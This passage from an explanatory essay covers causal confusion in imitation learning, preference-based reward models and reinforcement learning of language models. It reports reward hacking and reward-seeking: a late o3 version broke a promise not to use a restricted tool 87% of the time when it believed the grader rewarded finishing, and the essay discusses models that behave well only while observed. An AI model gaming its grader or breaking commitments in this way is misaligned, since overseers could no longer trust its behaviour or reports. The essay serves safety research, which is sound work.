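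The error persists over repeated choices. In another example, a gambler faces five slot machines. The best one pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert plays the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. Suppose an imitator plays machine 3 and loses. The loss should divide the odds that machine 3 is the best, relative to any other machine, by 3 (0.75/0.25). But if the imitator also treats its own choice as if the expert had made it, it multiplies those odds by 6 (0.6/0.1). The odds therefore double, and the imitator becomes more confident that machine 3 is the best after losing on it.

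In two of three sample runs of 20 rounds, an imitator that made this mistake settled mostly on a wrong machine. An imitator that learned only from the results of its choices was mostly playing the best machine by the end of all three.

The hidden information can also be the expert's goal. An imitator that starts on the wrong task by chance could then take its own first steps as evidence that this was the intended task, and continue it competently. Ortega and colleagues expect similar errors in language models, which learn from text whose writers knew things they didn't write down.

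More recordings don't remove this bias, because they leave out the same hidden information. An expert who knows the hidden information can help by saying, during training, what they would do in the situations that the learner's own actions lead to. DAgger collects the same kind of labels for a different reason. Ortega and colleagues considered the problem without such an expert unsolved in general, although they expected it to matter little when the observations soon reveal what the expert knew.

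## Reward models learned from human preferences

Nobody can write a program that judges whether an answer is helpful as reliably as CoinRun's program detects when the agent touches the coin. Developers of language models therefore often train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which of two answers people will prefer. They then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

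The benchmark evidence may apply most directly to reward models, because they are ordinary predictors of human judgements. As with the diabetes survey, the inputs leave out some causes of what is being predicted, such as what the person judging wanted and how much they knew. People also judge inconsistently, and people who ask different kinds of questions may have different tastes. Under these conditions, a reward model that uses every feature of an answer should best predict new judgements of the same kind. But developers then train another model to maximize those predictions, which nobody did with the benchmark models.

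### From comparisons to a policy

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, describe the usual procedure. It starts with a language model that developers have already trained on good examples of the task, and continues in three steps:

1. People see two answers, y₁ and y₂, to the same prompt x and pick the one they prefer.
2. Developers fit a reward model r to these choices. They usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers y₁ is σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives 73%. Training looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable.
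3. Reinforcement learning adjusts the language model, now called the policy π, to maximize its average reward minus β · KL(π ‖ π_ref). The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the original model, π_ref, and β sets the penalty for moving.

A reward model can learn to favour a feature such as length for two reasons. Longer answers may happen to be better in the training data, in which case length is a spurious correlate of quality. People may also favour length for its own sake, in which case it is a real cause of their choices. Both reasons can also apply to agreement with the user, which people may like because it flatters them.

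If people favour length itself, a causal method that correctly finds the causes of their choices will keep length, just as the method in the earlier code-labelling example kept the engineer's verdict. So somebody still has to decide which causes of a judgement should count.

### How optimization enlarges the shift

A small bias can grow in the third step. Suppose, for example, that when two answers are equally good but one is longer by a standard deviation, people choose the longer one 60% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model then gives each standard deviation of length log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.405 points of reward.

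The best policy in the third step gives each answer a probability proportional to π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). If β is 0.1, the original model's answer lengths are normally distributed, and only length affects the reward, then the average length rises by 0.405/0.1, or about 4 standard deviations. About 1 in 40,000 of the original model's answers was at least that long. A length bias that barely matters for predicting people's choices therefore moves the policy almost entirely outside the data they judged.

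The formula only changes how common each answer is, so in principle this is the kind of reweighting that plausibly explains many of the benchmark shifts. But the new weights are so extreme that a realistic training set contains few or no examples of the answers the policy now gives. The policy also moves towards whatever the reward model overrates, whereas the differences between people in New England and other Americans don't come from exploiting an income predictor's errors.

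*CoRe* (2026) studied a video generator trained against a fixed reward model. It compared real and generated videos by the internal features from which the reward model computes its score. On average, only 1.3% of a video's nearest neighbours came from the other group. The generated videos all received high rewards and lay in a region of the feature space where the reward model had no training data.

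### Accurate reward models and failed policies

Tien, He and colleagues (2022) published the first systematic study of the problem, *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. They used simulated robots with a known true reward and computed the preferences from it. The three tasks were touching a target with a robot arm (Reacher), feeding a person with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a person's arm. The reward models learned from 52,326 comparisons, and their inputs contained everything needed to work out the true reward.

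| Task | Reward model's test accuracy | Policy's success with learned reward | Policy's success with true reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The learned rewards scored these policies higher than the policies trained on the true reward, so reinforcement learning had optimised the learned rewards successfully and the fault was in the rewards themselves. In Reacher, the arm folded up and spun very fast because speed was slightly correlated with reward in the training data. In the training data for the feeding task, the spoon nearly always approached the face from the front. The reward model learned to favour a lower signed distance to the mouth, which is negative behind the mouth, so the robot moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head.

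Removing the non-causal inputs greatly improved the Reacher policy and made the reward model slightly more accurate. This is the opposite of the tabular result, but it fits the earlier explanation of that result, because Reacher's inputs included every cause of the reward. Removing non-causal inputs didn't help in the feeding task, where the misused input was itself a cause, because a model limited to the right causes can still mislearn how each one affects the reward.

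In a separate comparison on the feeding task, Tien and colleagues hid some of the causes of the reward, including how much food had reached the mouth. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food, and its success rate fell from 97% to 4%. A policy trained on the true reward with the same restricted view succeeded 99% of the time, so the failure came from the information missing from the reward model, not from the policy's restricted view.

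They also measured the distance between the learned rewards and the true one. A larger network was closer to the truth than a smaller one on the reward model's training data (0.210 against 0.233), but further away on the situations that policies reached during reinforcement learning (0.707 against 0.598). Rewards learned from noisy preferences showed the same reversal when compared with rewards learned from perfect ones. These reversals are the kind of breakdown in accuracy on the line that Salaudeen and colleagues found missing from most popular benchmarks.

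Limited data is an alternative explanation, and it fits some tasks better than others. When Tien and colleagues increased the number of comparisons from 780 to 7,140 and then to 52,326, success at feeding rose from 6% to 44% to 60%. Reacher improved only from 4% to 10%, and itch scratching never exceeded 1.3%. In HalfCheetah, a running task whose reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, the learned reward was badly wrong only with the smallest dataset.

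These figures don't fully answer the objection, because each dataset compared every possible pair of runs from a set of 40, 120 or 324 recorded runs. The largest dataset had 67 times as many comparisons as the smallest but only about 8 times as many runs, and all the runs came from an expert policy with random actions mixed in. The training data may have lacked variety more than quantity.

A preliminary experiment added runs from the latest policy, with new preferences, to the reward model's training data over 50 rounds. The policies still did poorly, even though the new runs should have included their failures. Penalizing the policy for leaving the training data made the results worse, apparently because the policy exploited errors in the network that computed the penalty.

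Tien and colleagues distinguish their setting from goal misgeneralization because their policy was trained on a wrong reward. But in their main experiments the preferences were correct, and the reward model generalized wrongly from them. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls this reward confusion and compares it with the CoinRun agent's mistake. Preventing either failure calls for much the same remedy, data that separates the cause from its correlates.

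### What preference data can reveal

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, set out what such data must contain. They treat each comparison like a medical trial, in which the prompt and the two answers are the treatment and the person's choice is the outcome. A reward model has to predict what somebody would choose if they saw a different pair. Three assumptions are enough to make that possible from recorded choices:

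- **Consistency:** the recorded choice is the one the person would make when shown those texts.
- **Unconfoundedness:** no hidden factor influences both which texts people see and what they prefer.
- **Positivity:** every combination of prompt and answers has some chance of appearing.

The second assumption often fails because users write their own prompts. Medical experts ask more technical questions than other people and also prefer more technical answers. A reward model trained on their choices could wrongly predict that anyone who asks a technical question wants an answer full of jargon.

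No dataset can satisfy the third assumption for whole texts. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore assume that a text affects preferences only through a limited set of underlying features, such as truthfulness and tone. Every combination of those features then only needs to have some chance of appearing, a condition they call latent positivity.

Their first experiment tested the effect of making some combinations rare in training. They scored real answers from 0 to 5 for truthfulness and for following instructions, and defined the reward as one quarter of the truthfulness score plus three quarters of the instruction-following score. They then trained reward models on data with different correlations between the two scores, and tested them on data where the correlation was negative.

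| Correlation in training | Accuracy, same correlation | Accuracy, negative correlation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

The correlation in the full dataset is 0.63, so the third row is close to ordinary practice. Both features cause the reward, so restricting the model to causes would change nothing. The difficulty is learning their weights. For example, an answer that scores 5 for truthfulness and 3 for following instructions has a true reward of 3.5, while one that scores 1 and 5 has a true reward of 4. A model that weighted the two features equally would prefer the first answer, but if the scores nearly always rise together, training seldom penalizes that mistake. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar call this a statistical problem because unlimited data would solve it.

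The second experiment concerns confounding. Some judges cared about helpfulness and others about harmlessness, and the researchers varied how often a judge's prompts matched their objective, from half the time to always. They compared three reward model designs and gave each model the judge's objective as an input. Two designs drew on causal ideas. One computed a shared representation of the text before applying the judge's objective, and the other also removed information about the objective from that representation. When prompts and objectives always matched, all three designs scored below 55% on mismatched cases, barely better than guessing.

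Every design improved when training included some mismatched cases, and the two causal designs did better than the basic one. The design that removed information about the objective did best, especially when mismatches were rare. Causal structure therefore helped the reward models learn more from informative data, but it couldn't replace that data.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar conclude that developers should intervene when they collect preferences. For example, they could assign prompts to judges at random and vary one feature of an answer at a time. They could also ask judges for their reasons, because real datasets don't record the judge's objective as this experiment did. The three assumptions are sufficient but not necessary, and data from several environments may allow weaker ones.

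### Adding interventions and reasons

Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, tested the suggestion about reasons. In their simulated tasks, a robot had to handle the larger of two cubes. During training, the larger cube was always red in two tasks and always blue in the other two, and the test swapped the colours. Their method turns a stated reason, such as "the cube is larger", into a direction in the reward model's internal representation. It trains the part along that direction to explain the preference and discourages the rest from doing so.

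These are average accuracies over the four tasks, with camera images as input:

| Training | Original colours | Swapped colours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each task separately | 95.3% | 32.3% |
| All four tasks together | 96.4% | 70.5% |
| All four, with reasons as an extra training target | 96.5% | 88.9% |
| All four, with the new method | 99.3% | 98.5% |

The models trained on one task were 32.3% accurate, which is worse than guessing, so they had largely learned colour. Training on all four tasks removed much of the problem without any causal method, because colour no longer predicted the right cube across tasks. Adding reasons then closed most of the remaining gap in accuracy.

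Another of their experiments is relevant to the limited-data objection. With two tasks and up to 2,000 comparisons for each, ordinary training improved only slightly as the dataset grew, while the new method reached 91.3% on the harder task after the colour swap. However, the preferences and reasons were synthetic, and real people may give vague or mistaken reasons.

For language models, *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) introduces Crome, a method that generates the interventions without needing a list of spurious features in advance. A language model lists attributes that make an answer good, such as factual accuracy, and rewrites existing answers to be better or worse on one attribute at a time. Crome also pairs two answers with an unrelated question and labels them as tied, which teaches the reward model to ignore differences in style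 when neither answer is relevant.

On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, Crome raised a 9-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 81.2% with ordinary training to 87.8%. RRM, another method that also adds artificial comparisons, reached 82.5%. But in three of six comparisons between the two methods, Crome did worse on the difficult chat questions.

The rewritten answers also contain information from the writing model about what makes an answer good, which wasn't available in ordinary training. When Srivastava and colleagues used a smaller writing model, Crome still raised accuracy over ordinary training, from 80.6% to 85.2%. The gain was larger on versions of the test with paraphrases, irrelevant text and other changes that preserve the meaning, where accuracy rose from 60.0% to 67.9%.

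*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) defines the failure these tests look for: an edit that preserves an answer's meaning reverses the reward model's preference. In *DynaCF*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) use such edits during training. They apply simple rules to change the formatting, wordiness or tone of the preferred answer, and give less weight to comparisons where this greatly changes the reward model's preference.

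On the hard part of another benchmark, where superficial cues are less reliable, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 50.0% for a smaller model and from 49.8% to 54.4% for a larger one. Accuracy on the easy part hardly changed. Guessing would score 50%, so the smaller model was no longer misled on balance, but it did no better than chance at recognizing the better answer. The weights also had to be updated during training. Computing them only once, before training, gave 38.5%, worse than ordinary training.

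### Inferring invariance from existing preferences

Other methods use only the comparisons developers already have. Wang and colleagues sort answers into groups by a named feature, such as length, and penalize the reward model if its scores are distributed differently between groups. They acknowledge that learning exact invariance requires counterfactual examples, so the penalty enforces only a necessary condition for it. The penalty can also remove legitimate differences in scores. If longer answers really are better on average, even a perfect measure of quality would score them higher and be penalized.

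CausalRM, from *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), splits the model's internal representation into two parts and computes the reward from only one of them, without naming the feature. It compresses the part used for the reward and removes information about preferences from the other.

To test it, they added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the preferred answers in training and 20% of the rejected ones. In the test, the phrase appeared at random in 30% of answers. Compared with training on unaltered data, training on the altered data lowered accuracy on the original kind of data by 11.4 percentage points for the ordinary reward model and 1.7 for CausalRM.

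CausalRM may not work by finding causes. Its training objective rewards the first part for predicting preferences, so a phrase that predicts them well should end up there whether or not it causes them. Compression may explain the robustness better, because it discourages the model from relying on many weak cues.

CausalRM had higher average accuracy than ordinary training on both familiar and shifted data, by 1.7 to 2.6 points, for both mathematics and dialogue. On tabular data, by contrast, causal predictors were less accurate both before and after the shift. Crome and the method that uses reasons also improved on ordinary training under shift.

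But these methods all take the whole answer or scene as input and change how the reward model uses it, much as CAFE kept all the features of the census data, so none is a causal predictor in the benchmark sense. The researchers were also testing their own methods, whereas Nastl and Hardt were not promoting one. The closest match to the benchmark experiments is still Tien and colleagues' removal of non-causal inputs, which helped when the remaining inputs were complete and their effects easy to learn.

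Yang and colleagues also trained policies against their reward models, which tests something that accuracy on comparisons can miss. The table gives results on mathematics problems from outside the training distribution. The policy solved 80.0% of them before reinforcement learning.

| Reward model | Accuracy on comparisons | Problems the trained policy solved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 83.0% | 83.1% |
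| GoalRM | 82.2% | 88.5% |
| InfoRM | 82.5% | 49.9% |
| CausalRM | 85.6% | 89.6% |

CausalRM did best on both measures, but GoalRM, which doesn't try to separate causes from correlates, produced a policy nearly as good. InfoRM, which uses compression alone, was about as accurate as GoalRM on shifted comparisons. Yet the policy trained against it solved far fewer problems than before training, while the reward InfoRM predicted stayed high. The benchmark studies measured only the equivalent of the first column, so they could not have detected this kind of failure.

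## Large pretrained models under extreme shift

Before developers train a language model against a reward model, they pretrain it to predict the next word in a huge, fixed collection of text. Pretraining is ordinary ERM, and during it the model never takes actions and observes their effects. Researchers disagree about whether a model can learn correct causal beliefs this way, which matters because developers then use the same models as agents.

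### Whether scale cures causal confusion

In 2022, some AI safety researchers argued that larger models and datasets would not fix causal confusion. In their example, people wear shorts and buy ice cream when it is sunny. The model's data include clothing and purchases but not the weather. Someone in shorts buys ice cream 90% of the time if it is sunny and 25% of the time if it isn't.

How well shorts predict ice cream then depends on the climate. Suppose 80% of the days when people wear shorts are sunny in one town, and 20% in another. Someone in shorts buys ice cream 77% of the time in the first town and 38% of the time in the second. A model trained on equal amounts of data from both, with nothing to show which town a record comes from, will predict 57.5% for everyone in shorts. That is wrong by 19.5 points in each town, and more data from the same towns won't help.

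This is the missing-cause problem from the survey data, but the researchers worried more about what happens when a model acts. Telling people to put on shorts won't make them want ice cream, and may make them want it less by keeping them cool. A model that captured this effect might predict purchases less accurately than one that treats shorts as a sign of sun, but it would give better advice.

They linked the problem to goal misgeneralization, because a confused model might competently bring about changes that don't produce the reward it was trained on. For example, a system rewarded for ice cream sales could hand out shorts. If it still wants sales, it has a false belief and should stop once it sees that sales haven't risen. If training has taught it to want people in shorts, it will carry on even with better information about ice cream.

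Critics replied that the training text is full of statements about causes. To predict a textbook well, a model has to learn that the moon causes tides and that correlation isn't causation. People also learn most of their science by reading rather than by running experiments.

A large model may also be able to infer the hidden variable, the weather, if the text mentions sunscreen, a beach or the name of the town. If it can infer whether it was sunny, it can use the 90% and 25% figures separately, and those hold in both towns. The researchers answered that a model can't check a guess about a hidden cause without labels or experiments. That limit matters more for choosing what to change than for prediction, where a good guess is enough.

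Another reply was that the true causal structure explains many observations at once, so a model under pressure to compress its data will eventually drop shallow patterns. This should work for patterns that sometimes fail in the training data, but it gives no reason to drop one that never fails there, like the coin's position in CoinRun.

Later developments support the critics on competence. Models built on pretraining have become highly capable at many kinds of work, including work that requires predicting the effects of actions. Richens and Everitt's theorem implies that an agent that copes with enough different changes has learned much of the causal structure. The researchers themselves had thought that causal confusion was less likely to prevent competence than to prevent models from reasoning with human concepts. Current models have also had a lot of reinforcement learning, in which they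 act and see the results, so they no longer learn only from passive reading.

Capable models can still rely on spurious correlations. *The Trap of Trajectory* (2026) tested agents that store and retrieve past experiences. In one of its examples, an agent doing household tasks has to heat something. The type of task leads it to retrieve memories that mention a microwave, and also makes "go to the microwave" the right action. The agent can then learn to go to the microwave whenever a memory mentions one, whatever the task.

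The table gives results for one open model, Qwen3.6-27B, on household tasks in a simulator. The last two columns show how often it reasoned from a spurious pattern, depending on whether the data recorded the common cause behind the pattern.

| Memory system | Accuracy on original tasks | Misled, cause recorded | Misled, cause unrecorded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 51.9% | 10.6% | 7.3% |
| A-Mem | 76.3% | 39.5% | 61.8% |
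| Mem0 | 63.7% | 44.8% | 68.3% |
| G-Memory | 68.9% | 48.3% | 73.7% |
| AriGraph | 86.2% | 52.7% | 77.4% |

The memory system that helped most on ordinary tasks also misled the agent most often. Part of the increase over an agent with no memory is unavoidable, because that agent has no misleading memories to retrieve. But the agents with memory did worst when the common cause was unrecorded, as expected from the 2022 argument. An agent's actions also become its next memories, so it can take one mistake as evidence for another, much as in the copycat problem.

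The paper's remedy, CAMEL, removes the part of each memory's representation that comes from the shared context. When the agent retrieves a memory, CAMEL also checks whether it still looks relevant after small changes in non-causal directions. CAMEL reduced reliance on every type of spurious pattern tested without lowering performance on ordinary tasks. It isn't a causal predictor in the benchmark sense, because the agent keeps its memories and uses them more selectively.

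### Features that a model has but doesn't use

A network may rely on a shortcut even though it has also learned the right features. Its last layer takes a weighted sum of the features computed by earlier layers. In last-layer retraining, developers keep the earlier layers fixed and refit only these weights, using a small set of examples in which the shortcut fails. *Spurious Tool Use* lists this method, from work by Kirichenko and colleagues, among the remedies for spurious correlations.

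The earlier predictor (1 − w)X + wS shows why a little data can be enough. When the cause X and the proxy S are always equal in training, every value of w fits. If the training data also includes one example with X = 1, S = −1 and a target of 1, the prediction for it is 1 − 2w, which is right only if w = 0. Real features are noisy and numerous, so a real network needs more than one such example, but far fewer than it took to learn the features.

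If this works for large models, pretraining is more useful to the causal proposal than one would expect from its ERM objective. The model can learn causes and correlates together, and a later stage can determine which it uses. But somebody still has to know which shortcut to remove and find examples where it fails.

Retraining the model on data from after deployment is less reliable. The 2022 researchers noted that more training with the same objective may just teach the model the new environment's spurious correlations, in which case it would do well only until the environment changed again.

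It is also unclear whether the method could correct a goal. A goal influences a long series of choices, and it may not correspond to any set of weights in the last layer.

### Shortcuts in a model that uses tools

*Spurious Tool Use* shows that reinforcement learning can add new shortcuts to a pretrained model. Yang, Zhang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter language model on 500 factual questions, which usually call for a web search, and 500 mathematics problems, which usually call for running Python code. They rewarded the model only for correct final answers.

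In each training run, the researchers added a cue to every factual question. The cue was a reference tag, an instruction about how to format the answer, or a line that looked like a label from a web index. None of these affected whether a search was needed. The researchers then gave the model mathematics problems with and without the cue and measured how often it searched.

| Cue | Harder problems, without → with cue | School-level problems, without → with cue |
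| --- | --- | --- |
| Web-index label | 2.7% → 22.6% | 0.9% → 40.1% |
| Reference tag | 1.8% → 9.5% | 1.2% → 21.3% |
| Formatting instruction | 1.7% → 23.4% | 0.0% → 9.5% |

The web-index label increased searches on the school-level problems by 39.2 percentage points but lowered accuracy by only 1.4 points, from 84.4% to 83.0%. The model could search, ignore the results and still answer correctly, so a benchmark that scored only the answers would have shown little sign of the problem.

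Adding cues that suggest code to the mathematics problems in training had no comparable effect on how often the model ran Python on factual questions. The shortcut formed only for the tool that the model had learned to use well. During training, the model's accuracy rose from about 45% to 75% on factual questions but stayed between 45% and 50% on mathematics.

Mastery alone wasn't enough. When the researchers put the code cues on the factual questions instead, searches on mathematics problems rose by at most 3.5 points. Apparently the cue also had to suggest searching, as a web-index label does. The model had presumably learned that association in earlier training, in which case pretraining helped the shortcut form.

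The researchers also varied how consistently the formatting cue went with factual questions. When 80% of the training examples with the cue were factual questions, the cue still raised searches on the harder problems by 11.7 points. At 70%, it had no effect. In CoinRun, by comparison, moving the coin in 2% of levels was enough to make a clear difference. The 70% and 2% figures both depend on the task, and the 70% figure comes from a single cue, with one training run for each percentage tested.

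To remove the shortcut, the researchers subtracted 0.5 from the reward for each tool call that another language model judged unnecessary. They did not have to tell this model about the cues. The effect of the cues on searching fell to 0.3 points or less, and accuracy on mathematics held up.

These results cover only mathematics, where a search is never needed, so a model that had simply stopped searching would score equally well. The shortcut is also more a flaw in tool choice than a wrong goal, because the model's behavior was still directed at answering the question. The fix removes one source of error but adds another, because the reward now depends on a second model's judgement.

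### Pursuing the grader's approval

A language model might also learn to aim for high scores from its grader, the automated process that evaluates its outputs in training, much as the agent in the earlier example labelled code to match the engineer's verdict. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking and measure it by how much a model's behaviour changes when its beliefs about the grader change.

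To change those beliefs, they train one copy of a model on invented documents stating that graders prefer one way of writing a loop and users prefer another, and a second copy on documents stating the reverse. Both copies then write code without any instruction about loops. If 80% of the first copy's loops use the style attributed to graders in its documents, and 30% of the second copy's loops use that same style, the grader gap is 50 percentage points.

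Each feature of the design rules out a different alternative explanation. A model that simply read the grader's preference in its instructions might treat it as false or detect a test. If the documents described only the grader's taste, the model might act as if users shared it. Because the design sets the grader against someone else, the model has to favor one of them.

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to several versions of o3, an OpenAI model, saved during a training run that included no safety training. The grader gap, averaged over 14 coding tests, tended to grow during training. The gaps between other pairs, such as users and company leaders, changed much less, which suggests that the growth was not just due to later versions being better at acting on anything they read.

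They also tested honesty with a task in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found that it couldn't finish without it. The documents described either a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who want honesty, or the reverse.

| Version of o3 | Broke promise, grader rewards finishing | Broke promise, grader rewards honesty |
| --- | --- | --- |
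| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version broke its promise about 87% of the time before it saw any documents, so its good behaviour in the last column depended on its belief that the grader wanted honesty.

A shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), describes how the researchers checked the measure on models with known preferences. They trained three copies of an open model, one to please the user, one to please the grader and one to please company leaders. On short coding tasks, each copy had the largest gap in favour of the party it had learned to please. Training the same open model to cheat on coding tests raised its average grader gap from 33 to 86 points.

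In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) ran a similar experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The effect did not replicate. Olmo 3 differs from o3 in many ways, so this doesn't show that the o3 result is wrong, but it does suggest that reinforcement learning doesn't always produce reward-seeking.

The remedy that worked in CoinRun may fail where reward-seeking does occur. Moving the coin penalizes an agent that runs to the end of the level, but an agent that pursues the grader's approval will go to the coin wherever it is. Højmark and colleagues make this point about new training situations in general. A reward-seeker that predicts the grader correctly scores as well as a model with the intended goal.

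Adding situations in which the grader is wrong doesn't help either, because training then favours the reward-seeker, as in the dilemma Friedl and colleagues describe. Developers would need evidence from sources other than the reward, such as the model's internal workings.

The difference matters most when the grader is absent or easily fooled. A reward-seeker with no grader has lost its target, and its training is a poor guide to what it will do next. A model that pleases graders only to protect some other aim has no reason to keep pleasing them once they can't affect that aim.

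### What varied training selects for

Reinforcement learning can make a trait more common even if the trait itself isn't rewarded. Suppose half of a model's answers are formal, and formal answers earn reward 60% of the time while others earn it 50% of the time, because the model is more careful when it writes formally. If each round of training makes answers more common in proportion to their reward, the share of formal answers rises from 50% to about 55% after one round, and to about 86% after ten if the difference in reward persists.

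*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studied this process with the Price equation, an equation from evolutionary biology that relates the change in a trait to how strongly the trait correlates with success. In one experiment, the researchers rewarded actions for their quality and made an irrelevant trait correlate with quality. The equation tracked the trait's spread very well. A trait could not spread if none of the model's actions displayed it, however strong the correlation was.

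Varied training should weaken this effect for a trait that correlates with success in only some environments. It won't weaken it for a trait that helps in every environment, as reward-seeking may. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces van der Weij and colleagues' mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. *Physics of RL* hypothesizes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

 

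An invented example shows how variety could have this effect. Suppose training lasts 100 rounds, and each round multiplies the weight of any strategy that works in that round's environment by 1.05. One strategy is a habit that works in a single environment, and the other is to work out what the grader wants, which works in all of them. With only one environment, both grow by a factor of about 131, so neither gains on the other. With ten environments of ten rounds each, each habit grows by a factor of about 1.6, while the general strategy still grows by about 131. The general strategy gains about 81-fold on each habit, so it would overtake them all even if each had started with 50 times its weight.

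The toy model in *Physics of RL* behaves similarly. The less likely reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied the training has to be before reward-seeking dominates. But within the range the model covers, enough variety can always make up for a low starting probability.

Varied training can still help. Doing what the developers intended also works across environments, so variety should favour it over narrow habits. Variety removes proxies such as reaching the end of the level, but it doesn't determine whether the model pursues the intended goal or the grader's approval. That depends on other influences, such as which of the two the model was more likely to pursue at the start and how often the grader makes mistakes.

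Some of those influences can be helpful. OpenAI used reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios to train traits such as truthfulness and willingness to accept correction, in fields including health, science and education. The improvements extended beyond the fields used in training and persisted when people tried to provoke bad behaviour. The trained models outperformed an equal-compute baseline on over 80% of more than 50 benchmarks.

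Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, repeated the experiment with open models and their own training data. They reproduced the main results on GPT-OSS-20B but got much weaker results on other models. They suspect that their data wasn't good enough to improve those models, or that the newer models had less room to improve. Good behaviour can therefore carry over to new fields, but how far seems to depend on the model and the data.

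Benchmark scores don't show why the models behaved better. A reward-seeker that recognized the tests would also score well, and the late version of o3 was honest when it believed the grader favored honesty. Applying the contrastive method to models trained for beneficial traits would help distinguish models that have those traits from reward-seekers.

The order of training may also matter, because developers often train models to behave well after other stages. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* found that early goals persisted in agents trained in mazes. If early goals also persist in language models, later training could add a good goal without removing an earlier bad one. Maze agents trained on more features also later pursued more kinds of objects, but small networks in mazes are weak evidence about language models.

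### Shifts far beyond the training data

The causal proposal matters most for changes much larger than any in the benchmarks. A model trained on tasks that take minutes might later run a project for months, with its own budget and authority over other systems. It might also become far more capable than it was when people last checked its behaviour. Either change would give it options it never had in training.

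In theory, large shifts favour causal features, because a proxy can become arbitrarily misleading while the mechanism behind the target stays the same. But the size of a shift isn't enough to decide which predictor does better. The earlier example with an unrecorded cause gives opposite answers depending on what changes:

| Change after training | Causal predictor's error | All-feature predictor's error |
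| --- | --- | --- |
| Symptom's response falls from 1 to 0.5 | 1 | 0.68 |
| Unrecorded cause rises by 1 on average | 2 | 0.24 |
| Symptom's response changes from 1 to −10 | 1 | 158.6 |
| Unrecorded cause rises by 10 on average | 101 | 4.2 |

The all-feature predictor performs better after both mild shifts. After the extreme shifts, the causal predictor performs much better if the symptom has changed and much worse if the unrecorded cause has changed.

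A reward like CoinRun's has no unrecorded causes, so only the symptom can change, and the usual theory applies. Human approval, however, depends on what people know, what they can check and what they are used to, and training data records little of this. A much more capable system could change all three. In training, for example, people may understand plans well enough to approve of them mainly for their quality. If they can no longer follow the plans, their approval will depend more on how the system presents them.

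Identifying the right causes may also not be enough outside the range where a model learned their effects. A model that has seen only small doses of a drug may correctly learn that the drug cures patients and that more of it works better. At ten times the highest dose in the data, the drug may kill them. The model has the right cause but wrongly extends the trend. Testing a few larger doses would reveal the problem, but developers can't easily run the equivalent test on a system far more capable than any they have.

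The intended goal may also be undefined in the new situation. Suppose a new version of CoinRun contains silver coins, and nobody has decided whether they count. An agent can know exactly what produced the reward in the old game and still be unable to tell whether silver coins count. Neither more data from the old game nor a better causal model would supply the answer, because it doesn't exist yet.

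The same can happen with ideas like harm or consent. People apply them fairly consistently to familiar cases, but might disagree about how they apply to a system that can predict and shape what somebody will want next year. If the designers have no settled view, it is hard to say that the system has misgeneralized their goal. The best the system can do is detect that the familiar cases don't settle the matter and request clarification, as ACE did when it offered a person two candidate goals in *CoinRun*. An agent can do that only if it maintains more than one interpretation of its goal, which ordinary training doesn't encourage.

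Benchmarks with mild shifts can show how much performance is lost by ignoring non-causal features under ordinary conditions, and whether a method can find causes in the data developers usually have, but not which predictor to trust after an extreme shift. The first two rows of the table would look much alike on a benchmark, with the all-feature predictor ahead in both, so its lead wouldn't help developers predict which of the last two rows would follow.

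A series of increasingly large shifts would be more informative. In the example, as the symptom's response falls from 1 to 0.5 to 0, the all-feature predictor's lead shrinks from 0.8 to 0.32 and then becomes a deficit of 0.8. Researchers who saw the lead shrinking could anticipate the reversal. However, the trend would help predict only the effects of larger shifts of the same kind, and greater capability or autonomy may bring a different kind.

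Ordinary benchmarks may be even less informative for large pretrained models. New England is a new domain for a model trained on survey answers from the rest of the United States, but not for one whose training text covers every state. A pretrained model's good score there may reflect only how much its training covered. Researchers can build stronger tests by inventing rules or objects that no training text mentions, or by changing a model's beliefs, as Højmark and colleagues did. But people can still observe and correct the model during these tests, so a model that behaves well for that reason would pass them.
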